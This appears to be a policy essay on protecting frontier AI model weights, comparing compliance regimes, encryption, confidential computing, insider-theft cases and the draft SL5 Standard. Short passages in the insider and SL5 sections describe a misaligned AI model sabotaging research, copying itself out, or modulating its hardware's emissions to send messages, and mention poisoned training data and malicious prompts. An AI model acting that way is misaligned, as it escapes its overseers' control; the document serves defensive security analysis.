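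The hackers had a key, so they didn't need to break any encryption. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how they got it, but still didn't know the answer when the board finished its review. The State Department caught the intrusion with an alert its own staff had written, using logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra.

The board found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. It asked FedRAMP to re-examine old authorisations and hold special reviews by security experts, and it asked NIST to update SP 800-53. RAND's measures for SL4 include FedRAMP High. Under the 2023 rules, a company protecting model weights could have met that requirement while managing its keys as badly as Microsoft did.

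Microsoft's competitors also had government authorisations, but their defences were better. Google recorded each credential it issued wherever possible, so that it could reject a forged one. Amazon gave customers separate keys and tied each signature to a single request. An agency that compared only the companies' authorisations could not have seen this difference. Google had rebuilt its login system after a 2009 attack by hackers whom it later linked to the same group. Its defences improved because it was designing against an attacker it knew, not because of an audit.

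The case shows that a company can pass the government's checks and still lose the keys that control access to everything else. An IL6 cloud might not have failed in the same way, because the stolen email was unclassified and IL6 adds requirements on top of FedRAMP High.

### What gets companies to comply

Companies would not necessarily do better without audits. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study based on case studies and 17 interviews, is the best comparison of compliance regimes for this purpose. It covers seven US regimes (though one table lists eight) for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. One regime, the National Industrial Security Program, sets the rules for contractors who hold classified information.

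The researchers identify four elements that a regime needs, and regimes that were weak in one of them tended to have more gaps:

- An overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise. The office that enforces the US health privacy law was at one point down to 60 investigators, for more than a million organisations.
- Clear security requirements. The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants found it irrelevant.
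- Verification by someone other than the company. Some of the tools for checking payment card compliance missed known flaws, so companies with serious holes got certificates.
- Enforcement. Some electricity companies didn't fully follow the grid standards while these were voluntary, and in 2005 Congress made them binding.

These elements help to explain why companies comply, but Mitch and colleagues say they couldn't draw firm conclusions about whether compliance keeps attackers out, because too little data on the companies' security is public. That leaves a big gap in the evidence for the fourth premise. Counting break-ins over time at similar companies inside and outside a regime would help to fill it, but companies don't notice some break-ins and often keep others quiet.

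The study then rates four ways of governing AI companies' security. The first would be a law that binds all developers of high-risk models. The second would apply only to companies that sell to the federal government. In the third, the industry would set up its own certification body, and in the fourth, companies would regulate themselves with some government help.

| Governance model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
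|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Those in the security column mostly reflect how strict the rules could be and how many companies they would cover. Rating security this way assumes that strict rules produce it, so the ratings can't be used as evidence that they do.

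The reasoning about voluntary schemes is more convincing. A company that finds the rules too expensive can stay out, so whoever writes them has to keep them easy enough to attract members. An industry body has the least to offer in return, and its members worry about falling behind rivals who don't join, at home or in China. Mitch and colleagues do see a possible advantage, because people who run AI systems may know which cheap measures work best and may take rules they wrote themselves more seriously.

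The federal government has more to offer, but it faces the same problem. In the study's example of a scheme for federal suppliers, a developer whose models handle Secret or Top Secret data would need protection equal to RAND's SL5, and one whose models handle other national security data would need SL4. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as the Financial Times reported this December, neither could get beyond the lowest tier. The government would have to lower the requirement or do without their models for its most sensitive work, and an impatient agency would probably prefer to lower it.

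Legal protection is another way to encourage companies to adopt a standard. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes an Ohio law from 2018 that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have adopted suitable controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This gives a careless company a good reason to improve, but a company that already has the controls gains no further legal protection by stopping a more capable thief. If a similar law covered AI companies, a company that met the standard but still had its weights stolen would be shielded from liability, and others would bear more of the losses.

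### Testing against a stated attacker

One proposed fix is to require an outcome. The strictest tier in Mitch and colleagues' model law might require a company to prevent sophisticated state actors from accessing or tampering with its weights. The company could then choose its own methods, and it couldn't excuse a theft by pointing to a completed checklist. US rules for chemical plants worked roughly this way. They set 18 security objectives, and each high-risk plant wrote a plan for meeting them, which inspectors reviewed.

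An inspector can check for specific protections, such as a fence, but can't directly observe whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service. In practice, the inspector approves a plan and then checks that the company follows it. The plan becomes another checklist, but one written for that particular site, which is still better than a general standard. This approach depends heavily on the inspector's judgement, but with only a handful of frontier companies to oversee, a regulator could spend months on each.

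Penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in, come closer to measuring security than audits do. A successful break-in shows that the defenses can be beaten, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret, partly because testers put in much less effort than a capable attacker might. Ten testers working for four weeks put in 40 person-weeks. An OC4 attack on RAND's scale, with 100 specialists working for a year, would take about 5,200 person-weeks, or 130 times as much.

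Repetition helps less than one might hope. Suppose a company faces an exercise every quarter, each as good as a real attack, and the attackers fail every time for two years. A system that real attackers could break into 31% of the time would still produce eight failures in a row about once in 20 tries:

(1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05

So the company could claim with 95% confidence only that the risk per attack is below about 31%. To show that the risk was below 10%, roughly what Aschenbrenner's expert hoped for from a government project, it would need 29 clean exercises. Those would take more than seven years, and the company would replace most of its hardware in that time.

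AI makes testing cheaper, since a company could have a model such as Mythos search its own network for vulnerabilities all day. Attackers can do the same with any part of the network they can reach, so the company gains an advantage only if it quickly fixes what it finds.

Testers also can't blackmail an engineer or spend three years getting an agent hired, as a spy might. To make up for this, Nevo proposes giving them what the spy would have gained, such as an employee's badge and login. The rules of the exercise should therefore state who the attacker is meant to be, what access the testers start with, how long they have and what counts as success. For example, the company could put a dummy file as large as its weights on a server, give the testers an ordinary engineer's account, and record how many gigabytes they copy out before anyone stops them. Unlike a certificate, this would give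 the company a number to compare from one year to the next.

### Who could certify an AI company

The simplest choice of accreditor is the company itself. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, adapts the rules for SCIFs so that a company's chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government official, accredits the facility. It also replaces government clearances with the company's own vetting. Thiergart and colleagues are not fully comfortable with these substitutes, and the first open question they list is whether company vetting can be good enough without the government.

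The same doubt applies to the person who signs the accreditation. A chief security officer knows the site better than any visitor, but works for an executive who may want the data centre open next month. The government's experience with self-assessment is not encouraging. Health care organisations mostly assessed their own compliance in the early years of the privacy law, and when officials began auditing a sample, they found many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity rules, until a 2019 audit found some without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Mitch and colleagues conclude that self-assessment alone isn't enough. It is still of some use because it makes a named person responsible for a statement that others can check, but if nobody checks, outsiders learn little beyond the company's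 opinion of its own security.

The Pentagon now requires many contractors to use outside assessors. These assessors are more independent, but the company often chooses and pays them, and an assessor known for giving failing grades may lose clients. An industry body would have a similar conflict of interest. The Frontier Model Forum or the Coalition for Secure AI could develop into such a body, but it would have to be willing to report publicly when a member fails.

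Government testers don't have a client to please, and they know things about foreign attackers that private firms don't. NSA and CISA already test defence contractors for free. But government testers may know less about AI systems than the companies do, and the government is also a customer that wants the models soon. Private auditors could sensibly confirm the routine controls while government teams carry out test attacks, with specialists from outside the company helping those teams understand the AI systems. Both the auditors and the government teams would need access to the company's internal systems, which RAND reportedly lacked when it assessed Anthropic.

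That access creates its own risk, because a thorough assessment lists the company's weak points. In January 2024 hackers got into the online system where chemical plants had filed their security plans with CISA. The agency found no evidence that the hackers took anything, but it had to warn the plants that their plans might have been seen. Assessors of an AI company should probably work on its premises and leave the detailed findings there.

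## Theft by insiders and from machines that hold the decrypted weights

A thief who can't break the encryption on a weight file can look for a machine that has already decrypted it, or for a person with permission to copy it. The fifth premise of the argument for classified-data standards is that the standards close the routes by which someone would steal weights, so it holds only if they close these two as well. The premise can be checked against RAND's 2024 report on weights, which lists 38 attack routes in nine groups. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

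### Encryption against 38 attack routes

The table is based on the best case for encryption, in which a company uses approved algorithms on every disk and link, keeps its keys in validated modules and makes no mistakes. "Blocked" means that the attacker gets only ciphertext, and "hindered" means that encryption defeats some versions of the attack or adds a difficult step. The attack routes come from RAND, but sorting them into columns is a matter of judgement, and some of the placements are debatable.

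| Group | Blocked | Hindered | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | – | – | Flaws with a patch; reported flaws without one; single zero-days; zero-days at scale |
| Using existing credentials | – | – | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; exposed credentials; widening access already gained |
| Undermining access control | – | Flaws in encryption or login schemes; deliberate back doors | Bugs in access software; stolen secrets that a protocol relies on |
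| Going around the main defences | – | Less secure extra copies | Wrong settings; weaker alternative logins |
| AI-specific attacks | – | – | Flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that run code; model extraction; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | – | Reaching air-gapped networks; side channels |
| Physical access | – | Reaching a server; reaching devices elsewhere; opening protected hardware; armed break-in | Planted USB drives; defeating locks and cameras; military takeover |
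| Supply chain | – | Suppliers who hold company data | Bought services and equipment; outside code |
| Human intelligence | – | – | Bribes; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access the organisation approved |
| Total | 1 | 8 | 29 |

Perfect encryption would block one of the 38 routes to theft, hinder eight and not affect the other 29. A few of the nine favourable ratings overstate the protection. Eavesdropping counts as blocked because a tapped cable carries only ciphertext, but encryption does not protect against a microphone in a meeting room. Back doors count as hindered because the approved algorithms are publicly tested, but validation did not keep out the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

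Five routes in the last column could arguably count as hindered:

- Exposed credentials. Encryption stops an attacker from reading a password on its way to a server, though most of RAND's examples are things like sticky notes and keys left in public code.
- Wrong settings. If the company encrypts a file before uploading it, a stranger who stumbles on it gets ciphertext. But many cloud services decrypt files automatically for anyone with permission, and then one wrong permission exposes the weights.
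- Bugs in access software. Laboratories catch some of them when they test cryptographic modules.
- Defeating locks and cameras. The intruder still has to find the keys.
- Military takeover. The same is true of an army, although an army can force the staff to hand them over.

If all five moved, encryption would still leave 24 routes alone.

Counting routes is a crude measure because some are far easier or more likely than others, and it slightly understates the value of encryption. A cleaner who walks off with a discarded, unencrypted disk has the model. If the disk is encrypted, the thief must also reach the key or a machine that is using it, so the company has far fewer places to guard. RAND warns that encryption alone won't stop someone with physical access to those places, who can leave behind a device that waits for a legitimate user to log in. A USB cable with a hidden chip for remote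 control costs as little as $180.

### From the disk to the accelerator

Companies differ in the details, but a model typically goes from storage into service like this:

1. The weights sit on disks as ciphertext. The system also stores the file key that decrypts them, itself encrypted under a master key that never leaves a validated module.
2. A server that is about to run the model identifies itself to the company's key service. The module decrypts the file key, and the service sends it to the server, which keeps it in memory.
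3. The server's main processor reads the file and decrypts it. Readable weights now exist in the server's main memory.
4. The processor passes the weights to the accelerators over connections inside the server, normally without encryption.
5. Each accelerator keeps its share of the weights in its own memory and reads them over and over to produce answers, until the company takes the model down.

The validated module operates in the first two steps and protects the master key very well. But a thief who controls the server doesn't need the master key, because the server receives the file key in step 2 and the weights themselves in step 3.

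A thief needs only one decrypted copy of the weights and also has many places to steal it from. An Nvidia Blackwell accelerator has roughly 180 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary server with eight of them can hold an entire 1 TB model. A company that runs the model on 2,000 such servers has 2,000 complete decrypted copies.

In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in graphics chips from several makers, though not Nvidia, that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory. RAND notes that this data might include model weights.

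Keys are easier to steal than the weights because they are much shorter. Many experts think a side channel is too slow to leak a whole model, but one team that RAND cites used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from electrical signals outside the room. RAND's interviewees also said that companies give certain people in operations or the legal department "break glass" access, an emergency permission that can cover every relevant key. Staff in some of these departments know little about technical attacks, so an attacker might well start with them.

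### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights from step 2 onwards. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it works on Nvidia's accelerators. The server's main processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, a closed-off part of the server, and encrypts its memory. The administrator can start and stop this virtual machine but can't read its contents.

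Before sending the file key, the company's key service can require attestation, in which the server's chips sign a report on the software they started with, using keys that the manufacturer built into them. If the report doesn't match the expected software, the service doesn't send the file key.

The weights then have to cross to the accelerator. In one method, the processor encrypts them again and puts them in ordinary shared memory, and the accelerator copies them from there and decrypts them internally. The newer method encrypts the connection itself and avoids the extra copying, but the processor, the accelerator and any switch between them all have to support it. The accelerator holds the weights unencrypted and protects them by blocking the rest of the server from reading its memory.

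This would help against several attacks that ordinary encryption doesn't stop. An attacker who took over the server's operating system, or bribed an administrator at a cloud provider, could no longer simply copy the weights out of memory. Speed also seems to be less of an obstacle than before. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that even a whole rack of the company's Rubin accelerators now runs nearly as fast with encryption as without it. NVIDIA is describing its own product, but a company could test the claim in an afternoon.

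The program that serves the model runs inside the closed-off area and can read everything there, including the decrypted weights. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that program gains the same access. So does an employee who can get a malicious version approved, because the attestation report will then match the approved version.

A compromised server that controls the order in which code runs can leak the weights by combining operations that are each permitted and harmless on their own. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current accelerators have nothing to prevent it. One possible remedy is firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones that the company has checked in advance.

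Another weakness is that Blackwell depends on the server's main processor to isolate its memory. According to Thiergart and colleagues, that processor must be an Intel chip with a feature called TDX or an AMD chip with one called SEV, and it also verifies the accelerator's code. An attacker who defeats Intel's or AMD's protection may therefore not have to defeat Nvidia's.

Outsiders have trouble judging how good Nvidia's part is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, had to piece the design together from fragmented and incomplete public information. Only one component was open source, and the study offers reasoned guesses about the parts that experiments couldn't reach. The researchers found weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia. A company that relies on Nvidia's part to stop a foreign intelligence service has thin evidence that it will work.

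### Attacks on confidential hardware in 2025 and 2026

Chip makers don't promise that their products will resist physical attacks, and two attacks that research teams demonstrated in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, show why that matters. Both require someone to attach a small device to a server's memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50 in parts, and the TEE.fail team spent under $1,000. A lone amateur, as defined on RAND's scale, could afford either attack but would lack the skill to carry it out.

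*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail recovered the complete key that Intel's TDX relies on for attestation and bypassed a defence AMD had added to its chips. TEE.fail also showed that someone with stolen keys could pass Nvidia's confidential computing checks while running with no protection. A company's key service would then send the file key to an unprotected machine.

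*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt their memory, which only a change to the hardware can fix. Servers that companies have already bought will therefore stay vulnerable. The paper also points out that a well-guarded data centre resists these attacks better, because the attacker has to get to the machine. But technicians already have that access, since they open servers every day to replace failed parts.

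An attacker might not have to enter the data centre. An attestation signature shows only that the key came from a genuine processor, not that the processor is in the company's building. A spy agency could buy its own server, take it apart to extract the key, and use that key to pose as a legitimate machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a machine should also vouch for it. A simpler version is a key service that responds only to machines on the company's own list.

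Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software-only attack that recovers the root secret of AMD's Milan server processors, which date from 2021. With that secret, an attacker could presumably make a machine appear to have the latest security updates when it doesn't. Few new AI data centres will contain Milan processors, so this result matters less than the pattern of repeated attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites attacks presented at one leading security conference in 2024, 2025 and 2026. A company that buys confidential hardware should expect someone to break its protections at least once before the hardware wears out.

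Much of this favours the classified regime. Confidential computing is weakest against people with physical access to the machine, and classified practice controls that access with guards, locked rooms and escorts.

### Ding, Snowden and Teixeira

Insiders don't need any of these attacks, since the system decrypts the data they need for their jobs. RAND's experts disagreed about many attack routes but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Level 3 is the first level on RAND's scale meant to stop a disgruntled employee. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were still finishing level 2 and working towards level 3.

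The best-documented theft from an AI company is Linwei Ding's from Google, which Aschenbrenner used to argue for tighter security. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the original indictment, gives this sequence:

- May 2022: Ding, who writes software that helps GPUs run efficiently, starts uploading confidential files to a personal account.
- June 2022: a Chinese start-up offers him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He doesn't tell Google.
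- May 2023: the first series of uploads ends, at more than 500 files. By the end of the month he has founded his own company in China.
- Early December 2023: Google notices a new upload. Ding tells an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything.
- Late December 2023: Google learns that Ding has pitched to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It searches its own logs and finds the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first.

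Google also found video of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding's sentence was one year in prison minus one day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

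No encryption rule could have stopped Ding. He had permission to read the files, so Google's systems decrypted them on his laptop. A need-to-know rule wouldn't have helped either, because Google already limited the files to people whose jobs involved them, and his did.

The rules that failed were about monitoring and disclosure. Google logged file transfers, but nobody acted on what the logs contained. Ding's contract barred him from outside work that competed with Google, but Google had no effective way to find out that he was doing it. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went unnoticed for a year and a half, which gives little confidence that a trained thief would be caught.

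Ding didn't take any weights, as far as the public record shows. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the theft of more than 2,000 pages about Google's chips, network cards and the software that connects them. Those pages contain far less data than a weight file, which would be too large to paste into a notes app.

Edward Snowden's leak is a closer match for the theft of a model. Snowden was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance who worked as a systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii. He copied secret files onto removable drives and gave a large collection of them to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he took about 1.5 million files. The NSA's links and disks presumably had some of the best encryption in the world, but it didn't stop him because administrators worked with decrypted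 files.

It might have made a difference if the NSA had encrypted each file under a key that only its intended readers could use. An administrator could then have moved and backed up the files without being able to open them. Ordinary disk and link encryption doesn't provide this protection. An AI company could fairly easily encrypt stored weights this way, since the people who maintain the storage have no reason to read them.

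Handling rules failed or were missing at the NSA, which let an administrator connect removable drives to systems that held secrets and let administrators work alone. Soon after the leak, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for administrators. An engineer who can plug a drive into a server with decrypted weights could steal a model in much the same way.

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks at a Massachusetts Air National Guard base and had a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 he posted military intelligence to a chat group on Discord, first by typing it out and later by photographing printed pages at home. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Encryption doesn't protect information once someone has printed it. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had caught Teixeira looking at intelligence he didn't need but hadn't properly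 reported it. The unit also had no controls on what people printed, and some staff spent hours alone in the secure area.

No one could steal a model's weights with Teixeira's method. But the failure to enforce need-to-know would matter a great deal in an AI company, where the people who maintain the machines can easily outnumber those with a reason to read the weights.

### Clearances, compartments and two-person rules

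Defenders of the classified regime can reply that it has never relied on encryption to stop insiders. Classified systems also require clearances, split sensitive work into compartments and, for the most dangerous operations, require two people to act together. The 29 routes that encryption does not address are therefore a reason not to use a list of algorithms or certified products as the benchmark, but full classified handling does address most of the physical and human routes.

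The reply is correct and answers the insider objection to the regime as a whole, but it does not show that the regime works well. Snowden and Teixeira both held clearances and worked inside the full system, and in each case a rule that should have stopped them was missing or unenforced. Network isolation also fails sometimes. Many classified networks run automatic tests for contact with the internet, and one expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year.

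Two famous failures among roughly four million people with clearances is a low rate, even allowing for others that are less famous or still secret. At that rate, an AI company with a few hundred employees near the weights might never have a serious leak. But a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those few hundred, and it could offer each of them a great deal of money.

A company can adopt the measures that would have stopped the three men without being a government: blocking removable drives, monitoring its logs, controlling its printers and requiring two people for risky operations. Clearances are the hardest part of the regime to copy, and they stopped neither Snowden nor Teixeira. That is a reason to start with the other measures, but not to give up on vetting, because clearances may well have kept out people nobody has heard of.

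Encryption can help to enforce a two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues suggest dividing the secret so that no one person has all of it. In the simplest version, the company picks a random number *K*₁ as long as the key *K* and computes

*K*₂ = *K* ⊕ *K*₁

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. One employee gets *K*₁ and the other *K*₂. Either number alone is random noise, but combining them in the same way gives back *K*.

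A slightly more elaborate scheme lets any two of five employees rebuild the key. Suppose that each of the five has a 1% chance of being a spy. If any one of them could decrypt the weights alone, the company would have about a 5% chance of trouble:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

If it takes two, the chance falls to about 0.1%:

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.001

The real benefit would be smaller, because an intelligence service that has recruited one employee will try to recruit a second. The scheme also protects only the stored file. Once two honest employees have loaded the model onto a server, anyone who controls that server can read the weights without either employee's help.

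### How far a company can copy a clearance

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the SL5 Standard, has the most developed private substitute. It sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the people with custody of the weights. The obligations build up:

- SenL-1 and SenL-2 come with a standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and audits of the person's accounts.
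- SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs.
- SenL-4 adds interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel, and an agreement to work under two-person approval.
- SenL-5 adds intensive monitoring of work on the protected systems and restrictions after the person leaves.

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The company rescreens them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The draft also treats misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a separate kind of insider threat.

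A private version of the government's SF-86 form lacks most of what makes the original useful. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, while lying to an employer mostly risks the job. Government investigators can also check the answers against intelligence and police files that no company may see. Intelligence agencies rely on polygraph tests too, which are of uncertain value and which a 1988 law bars most private employers from using. Ding's contract contained a rule on second jobs much like SenL-3's, and he ignored it.

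The penalties for leaking differ too. Teixeira got 15 years for giving away classified information, while Ding got less than one year for stealing trade secrets. The cases aren't equivalent, and the law allowed up to ten years for each of Ding's theft counts. But Aschenbrenner counted the threat of prison among the advantages that only governments have, and a company doesn't gain that threat by copying the government's clearance process.

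State law can complicate screening for spies in California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) describes a California statute that covers many background reports by outside investigators. The employer has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. These rules are reasonable for ordinary jobs, but if the report is about whether an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service, a spy who requested a copy would learn what the investigators had found.

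Foreign staff are the largest obstacle to requiring clearances, which normally only US citizens can get. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them have become citizens, so a clearance requirement would exclude a smaller share, but nobody has published that figure for individual companies. Federal law also generally forbids companies from hiring only citizens unless another law or a government contract requires it.

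In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees' access to them until the government lifted the order at the end of the month.

Just Security recommends a middle course that defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades. Companies that handle export-controlled technology write a plan for who may see what, and they vet people based on their access and actual foreign ties rather than nationality alone. Under this approach, most AI company staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a security clearance investigation.

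This wouldn't solve every case. Export rules have exceptions for citizens of many friendly countries but no comparable one for citizens of China, the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. Some of these researchers would need individual licences, and the policy is to refuse licences for weapons-related technical data.

The government could reduce the difficulty by doing the vetting itself. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may offer AI companies. The agencies could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation, which would avoid much of the trouble with California's law. But an employee the government turned down might never learn why, and would find it hard to challenge a mistake.

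The burden of these measures depends on how many people need the strictest vetting, and the SL5 draft could extend a level designed for a few custodians to most of the research staff. It allows only SenL-5 staff to enter its protected rooms unescorted, always in pairs, but it also puts every workplace with access to the protected network inside such rooms. Researchers who run experiments on that network would need either SenL-5 vetting or a constant escort who has it, even though they mostly need the model's outputs and not its weights. If a company applied the strictest rules only to the isolated machines that can read the weights, it might need to vet only a few dozen people at that level, and it could find them without excluding most of its foreign researchers from their work.

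## Security standards written for model weights

The argument's sixth premise is that nothing protects weights better than the rules for classified data. Those rules would protect weights much better than companies' current practices do, so a fairer test is to compare them with a standard designed for model weights from the start. The most detailed one is the SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which aims at the top level of RAND's security scale.

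The SL5 Standard keeps many of the government's rules. It is a control overlay, a document that adds to or changes the controls in a general catalogue, in this case NIST SP 800-53. The finished version is supposed to build on IL6, the rules for Secret data in the cloud, which use the same catalogue.

Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, has 43 controls, while the catalogue has more than a thousand. Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because they want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A web copy marked as updated in June is still version 0.1, with 43 controls.

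### Inside the isolated network

The draft assumes that the attacker is the most capable on RAND's scale and that the target is an AI company that has almost automated its own research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design depends heavily on this assumption, because the network that holds the model has no connection to the outside world and can't serve customers. The public would have to use other models on other systems, which the standard doesn't protect.

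Suppose a researcher asks the protected model to design an experiment:

1. The researcher types the request in an office on the isolated network. The office can be in a different city from the data centre, but it needs the same SCIF-style construction.
2. The request enters a weight enclave, an isolated part of the data centre that contains the only machines able to read the weights.
3. Accelerators in the enclave compute the answer. They run only code that has passed testing and carries a digital signature, and they encrypt the data they send each other.
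4. The answer leaves through hardware that limits how many bits can get out each second.
5. If the answer is a computer program, it runs on confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network, which have no access to the weights.

Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. This rule will annoy researchers, who often work by changing a line of code, running the program and changing the line again. But it removes the easiest way for an insider, or a hacker with an insider's login, to copy the weights.

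The enclave's machines sit in shielded racks that weaken stray signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Such shielding is usually meant to prevent eavesdropping. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages out.

Incoming data is also a risk, because an attacker could plant text that corrupts a model in training or tricks it into misbehaving. All outside data therefore waits in a separate staging area for automated screening, and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available screening isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

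### Borrowed, altered and new

The table sorts the main parts of the draft by how they relate to existing government rules.

| | Part of the SL5 Standard | Government source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Text of the underlying controls | SP 800-53 | None |
| Unchanged | Checks on hardware suppliers | SP 800-161 | None |
| Unchanged | Alarm response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on storage | ICD 705 | None |
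| Altered | Accreditation and staff vetting | ICD 705, clearances | The company does both itself |
| Altered | Encryptors between sites | FedRAMP, CSfC | At least FIPS Level 3, from two different suppliers |
| Altered | Hardened, alarmed conduits for cables | CNSSI 7003 | Required even when the enclave's traffic is encrypted |
| Altered | Protection against malicious code | SP 800-53 | Also covers poisoned training data and malicious prompts |
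| New | Weight enclaves with no direct network link to each other | – | – |
| New | Hardware limit on outgoing data | – | – |
| New | Accelerators that shut out the server they sit in | – | – |
| New | Checks for harmless operations combined to leak weights | – | – |

Even the entries with new content fit into the old catalogue. The limit on outgoing data, for example, is guidance on an existing control called "Prevent Exfiltration", which in its general form lets the organisation choose the method. This should make the draft easier for auditors and security staff who already know the catalogue.

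Nearly all the new parts concern machines that hold decrypted weights, where the classified rules are weakest, and as written they are a clear improvement. However, the company's own versions of accreditation and vetting are weaker than the government's.

Some of what the draft borrows, such as soundproof walls, fits weights poorly. Thiergart and colleagues say that the choice of SCIF rules should depend on whether the company is mainly protecting weights and keys or also its research ideas. A company that cared only about weights could presumably save some money here.

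The online *SL5 Control Catalog* takes this idea further, with a baseline set of controls and four optional additions. The additions are for companies that, for example, treat AI as an insider threat or distrust the firms that construct their buildings. Two of the four are still placeholders.

### Two encryptors in a row

For links between sites, the draft requires at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. Each must contain a module validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. FedRAMP also requires validated modules, but Thiergart and colleagues deliberately set a higher level. They consider Type 1 devices better still and suggest using them if the government cooperates. They leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers they have in mind.

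The second supplier may matter more than the certificate. If each encryptor had a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could use, and the flaws were independent, there would be only a 1% chance that both were flawed. But the draft counts two suppliers as different if different companies make the encryptors, and those companies can still use the same security chip or software library. The flaw in Infineon's chips, which weakened keys in many manufacturers' products, would have affected both encryptors if both had used those chips. A better rule would also require the encryptors to use different cryptographic components.

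The draft keeps nearly all of the weights off the links that these encryptors secure. It bars enclaves at different sites from connecting directly, and it requires any transfer too big for the limit on outgoing data to travel on encrypted drives. The encryptors mainly protect requests, answers, code and research results. Those are valuable too, but a thief who broke both encryptors still wouldn't get a model quickly.

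### How long a theft would take

The limit on outgoing data relies on weights being much larger than the answers that need to leave. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the rate:

time = file size ÷ rate

A 1 TB weight file is 8 trillion bits. At 100 Gbit/s, the speed of an ordinary data-centre link, it gets out in 80 seconds:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 80

| Outgoing rate | 1 TB file | Same model compressed to 0.5 TB |
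|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |
| 127 kbit/s | 2 years | 1 year |

These rates are only examples. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a number, and list the right threshold among their open questions.

Two years is a reasonable target, since most weights lose much of their value in that time. To see how much useful work fits through such a narrow opening, suppose that the model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Identifying one of them takes about 16.6 bits, because 2 multiplied by itself 16.6 times is about 100,000. The number of tokens that can leave each second is then

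127,000 ÷ 16.6 ≈ 7,600

That is enough for a company with 1,000 researchers to send each of them about 660,000 tokens a day, or roughly half a million words, which is far more than a person could read.

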